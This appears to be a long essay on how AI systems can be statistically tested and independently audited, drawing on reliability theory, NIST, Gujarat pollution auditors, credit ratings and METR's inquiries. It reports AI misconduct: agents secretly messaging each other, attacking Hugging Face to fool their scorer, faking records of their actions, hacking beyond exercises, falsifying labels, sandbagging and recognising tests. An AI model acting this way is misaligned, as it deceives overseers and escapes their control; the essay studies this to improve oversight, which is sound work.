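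Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap, because testers find the common faults first and are left with the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as testers removed faults. Reaching the second figure took almost twelve times as much testing as reaching the first, but made the system less than four times as reliable. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years.

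Computers have since become much faster, which weakens the argument for some systems. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing would take only about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and that a tester can check in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found at least one realistic case in which engineers could measure software reliability, though he doubted they always could. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a numerical limit. What a tester can show depends on the system and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini added that when simulated tests are cheap, the main doubts move to the testing equipment and to the method for judging whether an answer is correct.

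To show that a chatbot gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in ten million, for example, a developer would need about 30 million test conversations with no dangerous help. It could probably generate that many, but people could not read them all, so another program would have to grade them. If that program wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, human reviewers would have 3,000 harmless ones to check. If it missed half of the dangerous ones, 30 million clean results would support a limit of only one in five million. Even the original target would allow a model with 100 million conversations a day to give dangerous help in up to ten of them.

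Regulators in this position have often asked for the tiny failure rate anyway and then accepted evidence that could not establish it. Littlewood and Strigini complained about this in aviation software. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini preferred that society choose openly whether to do without the system, use it with limited confidence, or accept a less demanding target, at least at first. They regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which seems right for AI as well.

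### What the calculation assumes

The formula is valid only under three conditions. The tester must draw the trials at random from the situations in which people will use the system. The trials must be independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next. And the system people use must be the one the tester examined. A careful hospital can come close to meeting all three conditions with a fracture detector, but for general-purpose models each condition fails in several ways.

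Test sets for general-purpose models are often deliberately difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied a model released in September, includes safety tests built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Such tests are a sensible way to compare two models, but they cannot show how often either will fail in use.

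Small changes to a test can also greatly change its result. When the British AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). The instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When the testers ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Neither percentage is the model's failure rate in real use, because nobody knows how often users will write either kind of instruction.

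OpenAI came closer to a real sample with a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. However, OpenAI's staff may work differently from other users.

**Leaked questions.** Nessler and colleagues insist that nothing about the test cases may reach the developer before the test, whether through the training data or the engineers' knowledge. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because once a certificate has commercial value, nobody can rule out that the questions were used in training. General-purpose models train on so much public text that this can happen by accident. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because a model's training data might describe older flaws,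 OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months. That helps, but such a test becomes less reliable as later models train on newer text.

Running the same question many times does not produce many independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, 3,000 results without a failure count as only 30 independent trials, and they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in ten instead of one in 1,000.

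Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, ran into both problems. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. The zero-failure formula puts the rate in the second case below about one in 6,700. That is impressive, but it applies only to that task with those instructions. Apollo used six test environments in total.

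**Conditions and measures.** A model's score also depends on the software around it, often called a harness. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI 3, a set of puzzles, with a harness OpenAI built, and 62.7% with the standard one. OpenAI's harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. If a claim is about what customers will get, the standard should require the harness they will have. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous should be tested with the best harness anyone can build, because criminals can build their own.

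A measure can also miss the property that people care about, as Epic's definition of sepsis did. Counting refusals as a sign of safety can have the same problem, because a chatbot that refuses every medical question gets a perfect score without helping anyone.

**Hostile users.** Tests on randomly chosen prompts show how a model performs for typical users. Nessler and colleagues accept that such tests do not predict how it will hold up against someone who searches for forbidden output, changing the request after each refusal. Even an attacker who only repeated an attempt that works once in 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of success after 1,000 tries, and real attackers learn as they go. OpenAI therefore also reports how well GPT-6 Astra resists adaptive attackers as the number of attempts grows, with the model passing only if it withstands every attempt. This is a better measure, but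 it still depends on how good the test attackers are.

**Updates.** Nessler and colleagues designed their procedure mainly for "locked" systems, which do not change after testing. They note that any change can make a model better or worse, and that only a new test can show which. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly results can go out of date. SecureBio, which examines whether AI could help people misuse biology, received early access to GPT-6 Astra's successor on 26 October. With the external filters switched off, one variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

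The episode is a success for outside testing. But a certificate based on the October variant would have been too harsh on the model that went on sale on 17 November. An update after release could make a certificate too lenient, which is more dangerous, and no tester would be checking for it.

### Models that recognise tests

Older kinds of software can't distinguish a test from ordinary use unless someone programs them to, as Volkswagen did with the software in its diesel cars. Recent AI models sometimes can, although nobody set out to teach them to. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

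Apollo measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5, at high effort. Because it had only three days for its work and the model recognised tests so often, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

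OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, took this to mean that later models in the series will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. But a rise between two models does not show where the trend will end. He is right, though, that counting written remarks misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

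Test recognition undermines the sampling assumption even if the tester has copied real use perfectly, because the model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 2,995 trials without a failure, but says in half of them that it is probably being tested. If the tester discards those, about 1,500 remain, and they support a failure limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, which is weaker but still useful. But if the model also recognised the other half as tests without saying so, the tester might learn nothing from the trials about how it behaves in use.

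A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered in its reasoning that the hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. If the model attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute pointed to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their instructions. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes it is being tested is therefore dangerous if it is sometimes mistaken.

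If a model suspects it is being tested, tests of how it chooses to behave become less reliable than tests of what it is able to do. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. But a test of ability can still mislead if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers told it to try, but did not report that the model had done so unprompted. If the developer allows it, examining a model's internals might help testers tell whether it is unable to do a task or only pretending to be.

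### NIST's face recognition tests

The American standards agency NIST has for many years run a testing programme for face recognition that avoids several of these problems. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers to compare photographs that the developers never see, such as pictures from visa applications and police records. Every product does the same task under the same rules. NIST then publishes how often each one wrongly matched two different people and how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person. Buyers can compare rival products and, when developers submit new versions, see whether a product has improved.

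Keeping the photographs secret prevents developers from training on them. A single protocol stops companies from choosing the conditions that suit them best, and repeated rounds test updated versions. The results are a far better basis for a purchase than a supplier's brochure, although a developer that submits many versions can learn a little from each score, and the results apply only to photographs like those in NIST's collections.

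The success of NIST's face recognition testing depends on how narrow the task is. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and official records usually settle which. A question to a chatbot may have thousands of acceptable answers and many harmful ones, so somebody has to write marking rules and defend them. Chatbot test questions are also harder to keep secret. NIST holds a copy of each face recognition product, but frontier models normally run on their developers' computers, so sending a model a question reveals it to the developer. Either the developer must promise not to keep the questions, or the tester must write new ones for every round.

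Using a single protocol also causes problems. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI 3 suggests that a common harness can badly understate what a model can do. Comparisons between models would still be fair in that all used the same harness, but a government checking whether any of them was dangerous could be falsely reassured. AI models may also change their answers when they detect that they are being tested, unlike the face recognition software that NIST tests.

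NIST's approach could still work for some of a general-purpose model's tasks. Experts can check a transcript of a consultation, a translation of a consent form or a drug dose extracted from a letter. A national laboratory could test models on a secret set of such cases and renew the set regularly. Hospitals would benefit from the results even though the tests would not cover cyberattacks.

### Whether statistical testing should come first

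Nessler and colleagues argue that a valid statistical test should be the compulsory core of any approval of an AI system. In 2023 they criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation while setting no testable level of quality. They compare an AI system to a kitchen knife whose maker has tried it on broccoli and ripe melons. The buyer wants to know how often the knife will fail on the vegetables in an ordinary household, and cannot learn this by reading about how the maker designed it.

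They have a strong argument against regulating the training data, a popular alternative. The draft law required this data to be representative and unbiased. But developers cannot predict how each example will affect a model with millions or billions of parameters, and a model trained on balanced data can still treat one group worse than another. Only a test of the finished model can show whether it does. They would therefore let developers train on any data and hold them responsible for how the model performs. One of the three, Thomas Doms, had an interest in this conclusion because he worked for TÜV Austria, a company that sells testing and certification, but the reasoning does not depend on his employer.

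The main difficulty is that their procedure begins with a precise description of the intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. People use the same chatbot to plan holidays, write software and ask about chest pain. A tester could sample from the developer's records of past conversations, but the mix changes as people find new uses, and an average over all uses would be of little help. A model could perform excellently in 99.9% of conversations and still help a would-be poisoner.

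Nessler and colleagues saw part of this. They thought it perfectly possible to test how an assistant responds to typical opening prompts and whether it produces unethical material that nobody asked for, but nearly impossible to predict what a determined user could extract.

Their case is therefore convincing wherever someone can specify the use. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool can test it on a sample of its own consultations, however general the model inside, and should not accept a supplier's paperwork as a substitute. Testing a frontier model for deliberate misuse has to work differently, because testers are searching for a failure. Finding one is enough to show that the model can be misused, without any statistics. If they find none, they can report only how much effort they put into the search.

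A standard can account for this by setting a threshold for effort instead of a failure rate. It might require that five experienced attackers with full use of the product and good tools fail to obtain a specified kind of help within two weeks. This requirement is explicit and testable, and a tester could repeat the test after each major update. The test would not measure the chance that a sixth attacker succeeds in the third week, and a certificate based on it should not imply that it does.

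## What makes a tester independent

If five attackers fail to break a model in two weeks, the result is reassuring only if they tried hard and the developer did not pick five who were likely to fail. A hospital has the same worry about a fracture detector when the supplier chose the laboratory that tested it. A laboratory can count as a third party and still have good reasons to please the supplier. To judge how independent it is, the hospital needs to ask six more questions:

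- Who chose the tester?
- Who pays, and does the payment depend on the result?
- Who decides what the tester examines?
- Who decides whether the tester gets access again next time?
- Who can edit the results or stop the tester from publishing them?
- What else does the tester sell to the client?

A tester can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose the supplier pays a university laboratory a fixed fee in advance, but the laboratory collects its own scans and may publish whatever it finds. A second laboratory, funded by a charity, takes no money from the supplier, but it tests scans the supplier selected and needs permission to publish. The charity-funded laboratory could more easily advertise itself as independent, yet the hospital should give more weight to the university's figures.

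### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the regulator. The scheme had some sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

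Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, and auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced. Where the old arrangement still applied, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 41% did. Auditors put 73% of readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

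The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 factories for a new arrangement, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
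- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the pool paid it than when the factory did. The researchers could therefore rule out that the new arrangement had simply attracted more honest firms.

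Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

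Because the researchers introduced all four parts together, they could not measure what each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a favorable report. Without random assignment, auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient, and without an adequate fee, they would go on skipping measurements. There is some separate evidence for the effect of the bonuses, because reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began.

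The most useful lesson for AI is that the same firm can be reliable under one contract and unreliable under another, so anyone relying on a test should ask about the tester's contract as well as its qualifications. The re-checks would also work well for narrow AI products. For example, a second laboratory could repeat one in five tests of fracture detectors on fresh scans from the same hospitals, and the first laboratory's pay could depend on how closely the results agreed.

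Frontier models are harder to re-check. The typical re-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit. A developer may change its model in that time, so it would have to keep the tested version available. Two skilled teams can also honestly get different results from the same model. Paying them to agree could discourage both from searching hard, so a bonus for each confirmed fault would be better.

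Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, far more than the number of organisations that can examine a frontier developer. Its regulator could also punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of those studied. Developers that face no penalty for a bad report have much less reason to fix the problems it describes.

### Credit ratings and the choice of tester

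Gujarat's auditors made up readings, but a client can also get a misleading result from honest testers by collecting several opinions and using the one it likes. This was a common complaint about credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling a bundle of mortgages could show it to several agencies, hear what rating each was likely to give, and pay only the one it hired.

Suppose that each of three honest testers has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous product, and that their errors are independent. If the developer must accept one tester's verdict, the product passes 20% of the time. If the developer can try all three and publish the best result, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

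Agencies that want repeat business may also become more lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to require payment upfront. An agency could then give a bad rating without losing that fee, though the bank could still go elsewhere next time.

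Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. One useful term would require developers to enter every outside test in a public register before it began. A developer that commissioned three tests and published one would then have to explain what happened to the other two.

### Enron and the sale of other services

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron later cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

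One case cannot show that Andersen's consulting work for Enron caused the audit failure, and the audit fees of $25 million a year were themselves a strong reason to keep the client happy. Andersen earned more than $8 billion a year and could have survived without Enron, but the partner in charge of the account had much more to lose. A rule that no client may provide more than, say, 5% of a testing firm's income would miss part of the problem, because the pressure falls on individuals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients, but companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

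Consulting creates another conflict, because an auditor that advised on a system later has to judge its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps an AI developer design its safety controls and then evaluates them. She adds that the White House accord of September 2026, which asks AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, does not define independence. Her own firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the risk she describes is real. Testers learn much about a developer's weaknesses, so the developer will want their help fixing them. If they provide it, someone else should do the next test.

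### METR's investigation of OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It takes no money from AI companies, but its 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows how much a developer can still control without paying the tester.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI then brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest improvements. It also asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

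METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two people from METR and one from Redwood found while working at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

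Many of the agents had exercises they could not complete by the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that would score them worked, so that they could fool it. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found a few that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials.

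**What OpenAI controlled.** OpenAI chose to invite METR and set the period it could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activities leading to the attack began in May, so METR's period excluded their beginning. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models' behaviour. OpenAI requested one of them, whether the nature of the exercise had contributed to that behaviour, which was reasonable but could shift some of the blame. The review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were.

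At first OpenAI also chose the evidence. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search, some of which they already had. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the collection. They learned only during this last visit that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their records, so a report based on OpenAI's first selection would have missed one of the most important findings.

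OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted in a footnote that the investigators had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. Still, a tester can want to stay on good terms with a company even if the company doesn't pay it.

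A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have as much access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. Under such a law, the company would no longer choose the investigator or the timing of the inquiry.

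METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were instances of an internal research model that METR could not question.

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observed that the company that made the tool was also the subject and the funder. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that one agent had acted maliciously by submitting harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. METR did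 not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out.

The credits differ from a fee because METR used them up in the investigation and donors paid its staff. But they still gave OpenAI some control over how much METR could examine. During the work, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text METR could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute. If OpenAI had refused, the investigators could have examined much less in the same time.

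The choice of model matters more than who paid for it, because errors in reading the evidence could affect every finding. A rival company's model would have had less connection to the incident, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its confidential records. Investigators could instead run a freely downloadable model on isolated computers and have it and OpenAI's model read the same sample of records. The downloadable model would probably be less capable, but investigators could then read the passages on which the two models disagreed.

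METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it accepts free use of AI companies' models for its other research. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. These rules deal well with payment and the sale of other services, but they cannot give METR a right to enter a company or return to it. The detailed account of OpenAI's terms partly makes up for this, because readers can see which questions nobody outside OpenAI has answered.

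### Who should pay

Apollo Research's *Our norms* describes a different approach from METR's. Apollo, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, generally asks clients for a market-rate fee, arguing that the field can't grow unless evaluators are paid fairly. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, declines other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the crudest form of influence, but a client that dislikes the result can still hire another evaluator next time.

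Every source of money has some drawback:

| Who pays | Why they might want an accurate result | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can fix faults before they cause harm | It profits from a good report |
| An insurer | It has to pay for accidents | It does not pay for harm that the policy excludes |
| The whole industry, through a levy | One careless company can damage all of them | Lenient tests are cheaper for everyone |
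| A regulator's pool | The regulator needs reliable reports to enforce its rules | Politicians can cut its budget or press it to favour an industry |
| Donors | They gain nothing from sales of the product | They may prefer findings that support their cause |

Insurers are a promising source of independent testing for products like fracture detectors, where claims are fairly common and insurers can learn from them which tests predict accidents. They are less suitable for the worst dangers of frontier AI, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

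A levy charged per hospital can spread the cost of testing more fairly. In the earlier example, a laboratory charged $400,000 a year to grade each fracture detector, which forced a careful supplier with only 20 hospitals to close. If ten suppliers serve 500 hospitals in total, testing all ten products costs $4 million a year, or $8,000 per hospital. The small supplier would then pay $160,000 and stay in business. But the industry should not control how the money is spent, because it could choose the most lenient laboratory for all its members.

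The Gujarat experiment supports a central pool, but the researchers raised the money for it themselves, so they did not test whether a government would keep paying an adequate fee. A levy that the regulator collects and spends would provide a steadier income. For frontier models, the regulator should also set a minimum allowance of computing credits before an investigation starts, so that the developer cannot ration them once it sees what the investigation may find.

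Philanthropy already pays for work like METR's. But donors who fear disaster from AI may prefer alarming results to dull ones, and they can stop giving at any time. A legal requirement to test every frontier model would need more dependable funding.

### Whether strict rules exclude the experts

A serious objection to strict independence is that few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for AI companies or may want to. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. METR therefore needs to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. Even with such staff, the investigators at OpenAI spoke with nine of its researchers to understand the incident and the data. Banning everyone with past ties to the industry could leave only testers who are easy to fool.

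The objection is much weaker for narrow products. Many university hospitals can test a fracture detector, so a buyer or regulator loses little by insisting on a laboratory with no ties to the supplier.

For frontier AI, the rules should distinguish between conflicts of interest that a tester can end and experience that it needs. Someone who owns shares in a developer can sell them or stay out of the evaluation, but someone who left the developer last month still has friends there and may hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit work, in both directions. They also suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract when no single organisation has enough expertise. A recent employee could then explain a company's training methods to the audit team without having any say in the team's conclusions. Knowledge of frontier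 models dates quickly, however, so a two-year wait might leave much of a person's expertise out of date.

The Gujarat case is somewhat reassuring because the regulator didn't have to find new auditors. Existing firms reported more truthfully once someone else chose them, paid them properly and checked their work. More auditors applied to join than the researchers could use. The supply of frontier AI experts cannot grow as quickly, but a regulator could start by changing who appoints existing experts and on what terms.

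## How much the tester is allowed to see

An auditor will learn little if the developer shows her only a chat window, even if a regulator appoints her, pays her properly and checks her work. How much she needs to see depends on the claim she is testing. To find out how many fractures a detector misses, a laboratory needs only scans, a reliable diagnosis for each and the software's output. But no test of the product on sale can confirm a company's claim that its staff are not using anything more dangerous.

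Writers on AI auditing distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the activity in part of its network while it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. A tester may also get access to the company's documents, staff and training records.

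| What the tester sees | A claim this can check | A claim this cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | The detector misses fewer than one in ten fractures at this hospital | A model that failed a hacking test was really trying |
| Gray-box: some internal workings | The model shows no internal signs of holding back on the test | A thief could not retrain the model to remove its refusals |
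| White-box: all weights and internals | The refusals survive an attempt to retrain the model | The company has no riskier model in internal use |
| Documents | A committee saw the safety results before the release | Staff follow the written procedure when a launch is late |
| Staff interviews | Engineers know how to halt a release | The model refuses 99% of dangerous requests |
| Training records | The recorded training data contains none of the test questions | The records include every training run |

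Some of these checks give only partial evidence. Even a tester with white-box access, who can see a model's billions of parameters, is far from understanding what they do.

Black-box tests can show that a model is able to do something, but they are poor evidence that it can't. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release, through a connection that let it send the model tasks and receive answers. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

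Access to records can turn up problems that nobody was looking for. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The outside tester was useful before it had examined the evidence, because Anthropic had to gather the records for it.

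### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. The costs in the table are their loose estimates, and the last column shows how feasible they considered each level in January 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or use.

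| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What auditors do | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities; read the documents; interview key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training logs and data; computing records; safety cases; staff from several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests; look for sandbagging; confirm that the model they examine is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
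| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process or decision | Monitor models and computing continuously; review major decisions as the company makes them | Perhaps early 2027, with large investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; data centres and hardware; the whole organisation | Inspect sites at short notice; take sample hardware apart; have separate teams check the same claims | Perhaps late 2027, with large investment |

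With limited assurance, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

Moderate assurance can also expose sloppy safety practices and a company's habit of reporting only its best results, because auditors repeat some of the tests and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. The auditors still have to assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest, and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

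A larger sample would not remove the assumption that the company has disclosed everything. If a company gives auditors a list of 20 models and leaves off the twenty-first, a perfect examination of all 20 will miss it. The auditors need to compare the list with something the company can't easily fake. METR did this on a small scale at OpenAI, using the agents' messages to show that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI then helped fill the gap, which a company with something to hide would not have done.

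At the two highest levels, auditors can use computing power for the comparison, because training a large model takes a great many chips. A company with 100,000 chips running all year would have 876 million chip-hours. If its records account for only 800 million, the auditors can ask whether chips were idle, broken or training an undisclosed model during the other 76 million.

A dishonest company could falsify the computing records too. An AAL-3 audit still depends on monitoring equipment working as intended, so Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were highest. At AAL-4, auditors would examine the hardware for tampering and reward employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect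 the other to cheat if it could.

It is unclear whether anyone has yet completed an AAL-2 audit. METR came close in some respects in autumn 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. The study's length and some of its methods fit moderate assurance, but it addressed only one question, while an AAL-2 audit also covers a company's broader safety and security practices.

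METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to other non-public information, so that it could assess the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its models. In it, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low".

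The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, including monitoring the models that Anthropic's own staff use.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf. They saw the internal version of the report and nothing else, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

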